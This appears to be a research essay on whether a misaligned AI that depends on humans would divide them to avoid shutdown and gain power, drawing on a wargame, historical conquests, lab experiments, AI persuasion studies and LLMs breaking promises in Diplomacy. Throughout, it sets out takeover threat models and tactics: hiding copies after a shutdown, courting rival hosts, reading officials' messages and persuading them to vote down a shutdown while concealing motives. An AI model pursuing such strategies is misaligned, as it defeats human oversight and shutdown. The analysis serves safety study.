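Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argued that an AI without its own industry would also destroy itself if it killed everyone. This was a reply to Yudkowsky, who had written that losing to a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. If everyone died tomorrow, Heninger wrote, the power stations would eventually fail with nobody to repair them. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, along with skills that engineers learn from each other on the job.

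An AI might be able to work out how to do all of this itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying. Heninger thinks trying would expose it, because people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. It could instead persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but it would need all of them, across several countries.

A commenter objected that Heninger overstated the difficulties by not considering the problem as an AI would, with every incentive to find partial solutions. For example, an AI could start by running only one or two data centres, which wouldn't need the whole power grid. Solar panels keep working for years, and some defenders of this reply expect hydroelectric and nuclear plants to run for weeks or months without staff. The AI could stockpile spare parts beforehand, shut down everything it didn't need, and use that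 time to design better robots.

Chips would wear out slowly enough to allow this. If a sixth of the remaining chips failed each year, a site that started with 10,000 would still have about 5,800 after three years. But the AI would have to build its robots with whatever tools were available, and any mistake that destroyed its only site would be fatal. The reply makes it plausible that an AI could survive without people, but it doesn't show that an AI that could wait would take that risk.

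A small hidden site is much more useful to an AI that people are trying to shut down. In one exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*, the AI openly went rogue. The players, who included AI experts and former senior officials, agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers. They still lost, because locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most players concluded that it would find some way to expand. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have helped them fight it.

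The players decided what the AI could do, so the exercise is poor evidence about real systems. But it exposes a weakness in the claim's third premise, that factions refusing together could stop the AI. The factions in the exercise did refuse together, but they acted too slowly. A shutdown that takes months gives an AI time to escape even if the factions agree.

### What the 2026 figures add

The number of humanoid robots is growing fast from a low base. Companies shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026), and over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3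 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

Few of these robots do work that would keep an AI running. Over 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or producing training data, while 13%, or roughly 2,900 robots, went to manufacturing. In December, Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept, and expected more noticeable growth there in the first half of 2027.

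Suppose companies ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, about what Counterpoint projects, and production then doubles every year. Annual shipments would pass one million in 2031, which fits Omdia's forecast for the early 2030s. If every robot kept working, there would be more than ten million by the end of 2033. If each lasted only a year, the world would reach ten million working robots one year later, because most would be less than a year old anyway. If each lasted a week, as in Lee's elbow example, it would take until 2040, and factories would have to make about 820 million robots that year. So durability would have to be very bad to ruin Cotra's forecast. However many robots there were, they would help only if they could do the jobs.

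AI research is speeding up too. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no significant bottlenecks ahead, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People were still directing the research. Employees with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, a far bigger gain than the estimated speedup in progress. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

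Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. That seems to rule out research parity, but not adequacy, which requires only that AIs make some progress alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation would have AIs fully automating their own improvement in less than a year.

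These results should shorten estimates of how long AIs will need human expertise, but they tell us much less about how long AIs will need human physical labor. In the debate, Cotra recalled Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within 10 years. Lee's forecast is long because of the time needed to build robots and factories. Faster AI research might shorten that time too, but the physical construction would still have to be done.

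An economy with abundant robot labour could grow very quickly. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that such an economy could double within weeks. An AI that had just become self-sufficient might therefore be weak for only a short time, if it had enough robots to begin with.

### Five stages of dependence

The table divides an AI's path into five stages according to what the AI still lacks. The stages are only an aid to thinking. Their boundaries are uncertain, an AI could skip some of them, and different AIs could be at different stages at the same time.

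| Stage | What the AI lacks | Factions that could supply it | Most promising route to power | Observation that would place us there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs permission for everything | Any computers or money outside its owner's control | One or two, each with a veto | Patience | Its owner can switch off every copy and confirm that none is left |
| Can survive hidden but not grow | Large data centres, new chips and a lawful place to operate | Any of several states, companies or criminal groups | Alliance with one faction | Investigators keep finding unauthorised copies after a shutdown |
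| Needs human hands but not human expertise | Workers, and robots good enough to replace them | Many countries, except where a mine or factory has no substitute | Division | Untrained people guided by AI repair power stations and run chip factories as well as specialists do |
| Self-sufficient | The strength to defeat a united attack | None that it needs to survive | Patience while trusted, division once people prepare to attack | Mines, factories and power stations supply each other for months without people |
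| Decisive advantage | Nothing that people could withhold | None | Force, or the threat of it | AI-run forces could defeat all others together, though people might learn this only afterwards |

In 2026 the most capable AIs appear to be between needing permission for everything and being able to survive in hiding. Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos for every customer within hours. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing. Keeping one going for months while people search for it would be much harder than starting it.

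As in the earlier bargaining example, an AI that needs permission for everything gets little from divide-and-rule. The exception is when the company or government with a veto is itself divided, as OpenBrain's committee is when it votes 6–4 on Agent-4. The AI would then have to win over one or two people, which favours quiet advice and good work over anything that looks like a campaign.

If the AI could survive in hiding, it would need one host with enough computers to let it grow, and existing rivalries might supply a willing one. Stirring up more conflict would make the AI easier to find. Once discovered, it would have more reason to divide people, because it would need at least one possible host to stay out of any joint shutdown. A single host would also have great power over it. By the bargaining formula, the AI gets 50 out of 100 from its only host and 67 if it finds a second that could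 replace the first, so it would benefit from finding another host soon, preferably one that the first distrusts.

The case for exploiting human divisions is strongest when the AI needs human labour but not human expertise. At that stage it can offer each country a lot, workers in one place can often replace workers in another, and a worldwide refusal to work for it would still stop it. Countries that disliked taking orders from an AI might accept them for fear that their neighbours would get richer or better armed. If the AI needs only a few thousand people, one ally is enough, so it has little need to divide countries. If it needs tens of millions, and some of the work is in places with no substitute, a conflict in one of those places could stop it. Division helps the AI most between these extremes, when no single country can supply everything it needs but it could manage without several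 of them.

The forecasts differ on whether this stage will last long enough to matter. Cotra's estimates suggest a year or two, and Lee's a decade or longer. In the fastest version of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, an AI might pass through the stage in weeks or skip it. A year or two would give governments plenty of time to notice what was happening, and an AI plenty of time to interfere with their response.

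A self-sufficient AI could gain almost as much from human division as a dependent one, and perhaps more. Suppose a united humanity would stop the AI 90% of the time while it depended on people and 50% of the time once it was self-sufficient, and that division halves both figures. Division then raises the AI's chance of success by 45 points before self-sufficiency and 25 points afterwards. But a conflict between countries could also destroy supplies that the AI needs while it depends on people. If that lowers its chance of success by 15 points, division still helps it more during dependence (30 points against 25). If the loss is 25 points, division helps it more afterwards (25 points against 20). Whether division matters most during dependence is therefore determined partly by whether the AI can keep human conflicts from escalating.

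People may not know which of these situations they are in. Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere, people still do odd jobs throughout the industry, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without human help. Governments might then spend months negotiating a joint refusal to supply an AI that no longer needed their supplies. The AI would have good reason to let the talks continue and to keep the governments from discussing an attack on it instead.

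## What history and experiments show about dividing those one depends on

No misaligned AI has gone through these stages yet. But people have often tried to rule others whose soldiers, taxes and obedience they needed, and economists have studied small versions of the same problem in experiments with students. Because both kinds of evidence concern humans dividing humans, they are more useful for testing the logic of the claim than for predicting what an AI would do.

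### Cortés and the people who fought for him

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people and a capital, Tenochtitlán, of more than 200,000. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses the campaign to argue that an AI could start out weak and still take over the world.

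On the way inland, Cortés fought some peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. He entered Tenochtitlán as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and gave orders through him. His expedition was illegal, and a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men in the palace, marched to the coast, beat the newcomers in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. By the time he returned, the city was rising against the Spaniards. They fought their way out at night with heavy losses and found shelter in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

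For the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Spaniards made up at most 1.2% of the army that took the city.

Cortés depended on his allies for much more than fighting. They fed his men, and their porters carried the parts of 13 boats over the mountains to the lake around Tenochtitlán. A local woman, Malintzin, interpreted for him. In the summer of 1520 the Tlaxcalans had something close to a veto, because they could have finished off his exhausted army. A year later he had so many allies that when some changed sides, the campaign went on without them. He had made his suppliers substitutable, and in the earlier bargaining example that is when an outsider has the most to gain from division.

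The Spaniards later broke their treaties and gradually took control of their former allies too. Cortés still needed native armies, which he sent against neighbouring peoples straight after the victory. Spanish officials didn't speak the local languages at first, and they collected tribute and labour through local lords. Tlaxcala kept a favoured status after the conquest. This takeover was much slower than Bostrom's treacherous turn.

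Kokotajlo also discusses the conquerors Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting, and ruled through him and then through puppet emperors. Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, and by 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

None of the conquistadors had overwhelming technology. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo pointed out that their early guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from earlier conquests.

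On this view, taking over mostly means persuading people to obey. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so a small force doesn't have to beat everyone at once. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, where the side with advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge. The AI would need only about as much of an edge in cunning as Cortés had, and no nanotechnology.

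If Kokotajlo is right, exploiting human divisions could do more for a dependent AI than delay a shutdown. Cortés gained an army this way, and an AI with no workers of its own might likewise gain technicians, soldiers and data centres from whichever faction most wanted to beat another.

### Disease, local aims and the choice of cases

Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war and killed people on every side, and critics told him he had underrated its role. He added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books. Afonso is his best evidence that they don't, since Afonso had no help from plague or civil war, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he got more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did. His case shows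 that conquest doesn't always require disease, but not that Cortés could have won without it.

A second objection is that the Tlaxcalans were using the Spanish. One commenter on the talk cited the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* for the point that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to each other and looked for allies against the strongest power nearby. To the Tlaxcalans, a few hundred foreigners with useful weapons were a way to destroy the Aztecs. They got what they wanted, and were treated better than most of their neighbours afterwards.

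Cortés didn't create the hatred of the Aztecs, and Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war he hadn't started. Both cases therefore fit the rivalry view at least as well as the idea of a cunning outsider splitting a united people. Strategy still mattered, because Cortés had to find the resentful cities and persuade them to fight beside him. The Tlaxcalans seem to have misjudged how many more Spaniards would follow. A government that takes in a weak AI to gain an advantage over a neighbour could similarly misjudge what the AI will become.

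Kokotajlo also chose successful cases. He defends the choice by saying that all three men came from one small region within a few decades, and that he found Afonso by predicting that a third case must exist and then looking for it. But a search for a conqueror doesn't turn up failures. Asked about failures after the talk, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Counting Cortés and Pizarro as the successes, that gives a success rate of between one in seven and one in four.

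Those failures aren't all fair comparisons, since most of the parties never found an empire to conquer. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the coast, later marched into Florida with about 300 men but found no great empire with resentful subjects to recruit. Only four of the men got back to Mexico City.

The Maya are a harder case for the argument that division helps an outsider. They were divided among many small states, yet the Spaniards needed about two decades to subdue northern Yucatán, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Cortés and Pizarro could each seize one emperor and give orders through him, but no Maya ruler controlled all the other states. So an outsider may do best against people who resent each other but obey a central authority, because without one the outsider has to win many separate fights.

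### Why the locals did not divide the Spaniards

The conquistadors quarrelled constantly. Cortés fought the men sent to arrest him, Pizarro's side fought a civil war in Peru, and Afonso's rivals eventually had him demoted. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited this by allying with some of the Europeans against the rest. His tentative answer is partly European cunning but mostly other things, and he presumes that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered.

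Some local rulers did try to exploit divisions among the Spaniards. According to Spanish accounts, Moctezuma exchanged messages and gifts with Narváez while he was Cortés's prisoner. Nothing came of it because Cortés attacked Narváez first and most of the defeated men joined Cortés. In Peru, Manco Inca escaped from the Spaniards who had made him a puppet emperor and led a major rebellion. He later gave refuge to several Spaniards from the losing side of their civil war. They murdered him in the 1540s, apparently hoping to earn a pardon.

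These attempts failed mainly because a Spaniard who fell out with his commander could still expect more from other Spaniards than from Moctezuma or Manco. The Spaniards shared a language, a king who could pardon them, and a claim on the plunder. Most of the Aztecs' neighbours had no such reasons to stay loyal to Tenochtitlán.

The same test applies to people who hope to turn one AI against another. If an AI informer expects other AIs to treat it better than humans will, it may behave like Manco's guests. Kokotajlo guesses that AIs will be good at coordinating even while they compete fiercely. If so, humans would have to offer an informer more than it expects to gain from coordinating with other AIs.

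### The East India Company before and after 1857

If dividing others matters most to the weak, rulers should lose interest in it as they grow stronger. British rule in India lasted long enough to test this, because the East India Company began as a trading firm and came to govern most of the subcontinent.

In 1757 Robert Clive, an East India Company officer, led about 3,000 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian, against Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, at Plassey. Siraj ud-Daulah had perhaps 50,000 men. But Clive had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of Siraj ud-Daulah's commanders, and the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, were part of the plot. Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the battle, and the Company made him ruler.

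The Company could not have done this alone, and it didn't have to create the split, because the bankers and the commander already had their own grievances. Three years later it replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim, whom it was soon fighting. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, so it could pay Indian soldiers with Indian money. It then needed the Jagat Seths less, and their business declined, although the Company kept borrowing from other Indian bankers to pay for its wars.

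By 1857 the East India Company had no serious rival left in India, but its army had more than five Indian soldiers for every European one. That year most of its Bengal army rebelled. The armies of Madras and Bombay largely stayed loyal, and Sikh and Gurkha troops helped the British retake Delhi. Many Sikhs disliked the Bengal soldiers, who had helped the Company conquer Punjab less than ten years earlier.

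The British government took over from the Company in 1858 and organised the army to keep Indian soldiers divided. It raised the proportion of European troops, kept most of the artillery under their control and arranged Indian regiments so that men of different regions and religions would be unlikely to rebel together. Lord Elphinstone, the governor of Bombay, explicitly recommended the old Roman motto of divide and rule.

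Britain was dominant in India after 1857, but it still wanted its subjects divided and put far more organised effort into dividing them than the weak East India Company had. That counts against the idea that division is mainly a weapon of the weak. It counts less against the idea that division matters while a ruler depends on its subjects. Britain was stronger than any single group in India, but most of its soldiers there were Indian, Indians paid its taxes, and it probably couldn't have held the country against all of them together. In this report's terms, it was dominant but was not self-sufficient and did not have a decisive advantage.

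The method changed as British power grew. In 1757 the Company could only exploit existing splits, but a century later the British could decide who served alongside whom. An AI might follow the same path, exploiting existing quarrels while it is weak and building new divisions into institutions once it helps to run them. If so, its most elaborate use of divide-and-rule would come late in the period when it still depends on humans.

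The British also divided soldiers so that they wouldn't mutiny together, but didn't want farmers to fight each other instead of growing taxable crops. That fits Kenkel's finding that a ruler who lives off people's work is worse off when they fight.

A strong ruler can misjudge how people will react. In 1905 the British split Bengal in two. Herbert Risley, a senior official, had written beforehand that a united Bengal was a power and a divided one would pull in different directions. Protests and a boycott of British goods followed, and the government reversed the partition in 1911. But many Muslims in the eastern half had welcomed the partition, so the attempt left a sharper division between Hindus and Muslims than before. Historians still disagree about how far British policy created India's religious divisions and how far it used existing ones.

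### Experiments on resisting a leader together

We can't know from history what would have happened if the Aztecs' subjects had been able to talk to each other in private first, but laboratory experiments can test the effect of such talks, at least on a small scale. Cason and Mui ran experiments on political scientist Barry Weingast's game, described earlier, in which a leader robs one person and pays off the other, and only joint resistance can stop the theft.

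Weingast thought repetition could protect people. If everyone expects the leader to rob both people from then on once either fails to resist a theft, the person who profits today has a selfish reason to resist. With the experiment's payoffs, that reason is strong enough if they value the next round at more than a quarter of the present one.

Cason and Mui recruited 378 students at an American and an Australian university and compared them with 144 from an earlier experiment. Each student kept the role of leader or subject for about 50 rounds. The instructions used neutral words and didn't mention leaders or theft. In some sessions the computer formed new groups of three every round, and in others the same three people stayed together. In half of the versions, the two subjects could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, though neither had to keep their word.

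Leaders quickly learned to divide the subjects by robbing only one of them. Nearly half of all attempts to rob both came in the first ten rounds, and the subjects defeated 69% of those early attempts by resisting together. After that, leaders picked a single victim in 95.5% of their thefts. The table gives the rate of divide-and-conquer in the later rounds.

| Grouping | Without messages | With messages |
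|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group throughout | 67.4% | under 45% |

Messages and repetition each helped, and they worked best together. Repetition alone was less reliable than the table suggests. When groups lasted eight rounds on average and could end after any round, leaders still divided their subjects 87.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate when new groups formed every round.

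Leaders also used repetition to punish disloyal beneficiaries, as Cason and Mui had expected. In the eight-round games where leaders went on to exploit people in most rounds, only the beneficiary resisted the first theft in nine cases. In eight of them, the leader made that person the next victim. So Cason and Mui shuffled the subjects' labels every round to stop the leader from knowing who had resisted. Joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, even though the subjects couldn't send messages.

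The beneficiary's message mattered most. When both subjects said they would resist, both did so 48% to 70% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. When the beneficiary didn't say this, the two almost never resisted together. Victims have an obvious reason to promise resistance, so their promises provide little information.

Simple yes-or-no messages are a poor way to build trust. In *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) found that successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when people could write what they liked. The freedom to write accounted for more of this increase than the extra chances to state an intention. People who could write freely still failed to stop the leader in about four cases out of ten.

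Factions are groups, and groups might behave differently from individuals. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, replaced every player with a group and found the same rates of resistance and exploitation. But groups of students are very different from governments, which have to answer to ministries, voters and allies.

### Experiments on buying off one buyer

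In Weingast's game, the leader takes something by force. An AI would more often offer something, so experiments on exclusive contracts are a closer match. In these, a seller who controls a market offers to pay two buyers to promise not to buy from a newcomer. The newcomer needs both buyers to cover its costs, so if even one signs, the newcomer stays out and both buyers keep paying high prices. The seller is like an AI that survives as long as one of two factions keeps using it.

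If the seller has to offer both buyers the same amount, the buyers are in a stag hunt. *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo, 2015) reports that buyers who couldn't communicate often failed to refuse together, even though the seller couldn't favour one of them. Letting the buyers tell each other what they intended to do kept the market open more often and made the seller offer more.

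But the seller can adapt when buyers talk to each other. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, found that when sellers could make unequal offers, communication between buyers led the sellers to divide and conquer. Being able to make unequal offers also made sellers more likely to shut the newcomer out. Talking protects people better when nobody can offer one of them a special deal.

In *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, Landeo and Spier (2012) also tested a version with a fourth player, a newcomer who would earn something only if both buyers refused. Letting the newcomer write to the buyers made them more likely to refuse together. The nearest equivalent for an AI shutdown might be a country that has no say in the decision but would suffer if the shutdown failed.

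Buyers were also more likely to accept contracts from a human seller than similar contracts from a computer. Landeo suggests that a human seller can prompt feelings of fairness and reciprocity. It is hard to know what this implies for AI, because the computer in the experiment had no stake in the outcome and only repeated offers that human sellers had made in other sessions. If a chatbot seems to care about people, they may respond to it more as they would to a person.

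In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) varied the order of a seller's offers to two buyers. In Copenhagen, 198 students played 20 rounds each. Each buyer earned 500 points if both refused. If either accepted, both earned 165 points plus any payment from the seller. The seller earned 500 points minus its payments if it kept the newcomer out, and 50 if it didn't.

| How the seller made its offers | Newcomer kept out | Seller's average profit |
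|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both buyers at once | 53% | 143 |
| Different offers, both at once | 59% | 166 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer public | 81% | 214 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer secret | 74% | 194 |

Being free to make unequal offers made no significant difference by itself. When sellers made both offers at once, they earned an average of 183 from other offers but only 119 from classic divide-and-conquer pairs, which gave one buyer an offer too good to refuse and the other almost nothing. Approaching the buyers in turn worked much better, because the first buyer knew that the seller could still buy off the second.

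In theory, this threat should cost almost nothing, as it does for the ruler in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. The first buyer should expect the second to give in, and so accept a single point. In practice, buyers almost never accepted a first offer of 35 or less. Sellers offered the first buyer about 185 on average and, if that buyer accepted, offered the second only about 5. Sellers who succeeded in shutting out the newcomer gave up roughly half of the 500 to do it. People will turn down an insulting bribe even when refusing is likely to hurt them, so an AI that relied on the theory would offer too little.

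The exclusion rate did not differ significantly when sellers hid the first offer from the second buyer. The working paper *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2008) even found that secret offers made it harder for a seller to shut out the newcomer profitably. So an AI that made private deals with factions might avoid exposure without gaining much bargaining power.

### How an AI's position would differ

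The leaders in these experiments could learn by failing. They tried robbing both subjects, lost a few points when that failed, and switched to a better method. A misaligned AI caught on its first attempt might not get a second, unless it could practise on simulated people or in small cases that nobody linked together.

The stakes differ too, since a student who took the leader's share did come out ahead. The experiments therefore probably understate how much people who understand the danger from a misaligned AI would resist. They may overstate how much other people would resist, because the subjects always knew someone was taking their money.

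An AI's largest advantage over Cortés or a seller in a laboratory could be in communication. The subjects' messages helped them resist partly because the leader couldn't read them. Cason and Mui infer that leaders have a reason to make their subordinates' conversations observable, and an AI that drafts, translates or summarises officials' messages might see them without doing anything extra. It could also approach factions one at a time, in their own languages, within minutes. Officials planning a shutdown could keep their talks away from the AI and hide which of them first proposed it, as the shuffled labels did in the laboratory.

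The AI would also be worse off than the Spaniards because the company hosting it can cut the power, while the people of Tenochtitlán had to fight Cortés in the streets to get rid of him. Until the AI has copies elsewhere, it depends on one host that can end its campaign by refusing to help, as Cortés depended on Tlaxcala when he reached it in 1520.

People may also have the advantage of experience this time. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards did well partly because they had met and conquered other peoples before, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with anyone like them. An AI would presumably be attempting its first takeover. The people it faced would have read about Cortés and would have years of practice with weaker AI systems, including some that had misbehaved.

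## Whether AI systems can play people against each other, and whether they do

An AI that depends on humans would exploit their divisions only if it had both the ability and the inclination. Today's AI systems provide separate evidence on each. A model that argues very well when researchers ask it to may never use that skill on its own initiative, and a model that deceives people may be bad at politics.

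### Winning arguments with strangers

The best evidence of ability comes from one-to-one conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human experts compete to change people's minds about ten British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

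The human experts were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than the coached debaters did, and it lost this lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

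The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. An AI trying to make two groups distrust each other could therefore mix invented grievances with real ones without becoming much less persuasive, at least until somebody checked.

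The advantage extended to small amounts of real money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But giving away a few pence is very different from defying an employer or breaking with an ally.

These effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. A temporary change of mind could be enough to defeat a vote next week on shutting an AI down, but an AI that depended on people for ten years would have to keep persuading them.

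### Persuading people without their noticing

Participants in those experiments had signed up to discuss an issue. A misaligned AI might prefer to influence people gradually while helping them with other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this gradual approach in a study of 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

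Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for one open conversation.

This makes it harder for an AI to divide people slowly and secretly. Suppose it adds 1 point every eight weeks, but its earlier gains fade as fast as those in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, which lost about 85% in ten months. It would lose about 30% of its accumulated gain every eight weeks, and the total would level off at around 3.4 points however long it continued. This is only a rough estimate, because the two experiments covered different issues and opinions don't fade at a steady rate. An AI might also do better on a subject that its users raised more often.

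The difference matters, for example, in a vote on whether to shut an AI down. Suppose nine officials are voting, five votes are enough to pass the shutdown, and each official is independently 60% likely to vote for it. Suppose also that, as in the experiment, hidden persuasion lowers that probability by 1 percentage point and open persuasion lowers it by 21.

| What the AI does before the vote | Chance that the shutdown passes |
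|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion aimed at all nine officials | 71% |
| One open conversation with a single official | 68% |
| One open conversation with each official | 25% |

In this example, one open conversation with one official does more for the AI than two months of hidden work on all nine. Real officials may be harder to persuade than survey participants, because they have advisers, party loyalties and more to lose. But the open conversation would still do more as long as open persuasion was more than nine times as strong as hidden persuasion.

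Still, an AI can try to persuade someone openly while hiding its motive. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation, but people sometimes start one themselves. An official might, for example, ask an AI whether a rival country can be trusted to keep a shutdown agreement. The AI can then argue at length that the rival will cheat, and the official may take this for honest advice.

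The AI would have to hide that it wants a particular answer. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation that said the chatbot would try to persuade them and quoted its instructions word for word. This warning reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 policy issues. A simple label had only a small effect. So officials may gain little from knowing that their adviser is an AI, and more from knowing what it is trying to achieve. The developer of a misaligned AI could not write such a card, because nobody would know the AI's real aim.

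In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. An AI that gave an official accurate reasons to distrust a rival, but hid its own interest in the quarrel, would fall between the two, because the official could check every fact and still not see why the AI had chosen those facts.

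### Why skilled persuasion has changed so little

If AI is as persuasive as these studies suggest, its influence on politics should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026) looked for such influence in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and concluded that the studies' results hadn't carried over to the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology.

One obstacle is getting people to talk. During the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns used AI agents to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm had sent more than 3 million messages, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 messages. Few of those voters are likely to have stayed for a quarter of an hour, as the paid participants did. Foreign governments had similar trouble. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign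 meddling did not seem to sway* describes three groups of China-linked accounts that got most of their attention from each other.

Campaigns also spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of them, and Democrats won easily, as many polls had predicted. But an election result is a poor measure of division. Experts warned CNA that such campaigns could deepen distrust long after a vote. For an AI trying to keep people divided, that distrust would matter more than who won.

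An AI that people already rely on would have less trouble reaching them. If the dozen officials who could order its shutdown were asking it to draft their memos, it wouldn't need to text millions of strangers. But those officials would also hear from colleagues they had known for years. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only conversations between strangers, and they caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against human persuaders whom the audience knows and trusts.

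### Alliances and broken promises in Diplomacy

Changing one person's mind is only part of dividing a coalition. An AI would also have to work out who might defect, make each faction an offer, and keep the factions from discovering that it had promised them incompatible things. The closest thing to a test of these skills is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate, often in private, and then submit secret orders that all take effect at once. Their promises aren't binding, and they usually need allies to do well.

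Meta's Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022, but it needed special training on games between people, and later researchers attributed its success more to good strategy than to what it wrote. General-purpose models can now play without such training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. For four of the models, over eight games each, they also had GPT-4o pick out France's promises from the messages and judge whether France's next orders kept them.

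The models broke many of their promises, from 35% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. The rate depended heavily on the kind of promise.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support another player's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

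Duffy and colleagues read this pattern as a sign of strategy, since the models kept the promises that required them to give up the least. Incompetence could also explain part of the pattern. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the researchers report that models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. A player that promises help and then writes an invalid order may have meant to keep its promise. Attacking a partner by accident is harder, so the share of non-aggression promises that were broken, 19% to 49%, is probably a better guide to deliberate betrayal.

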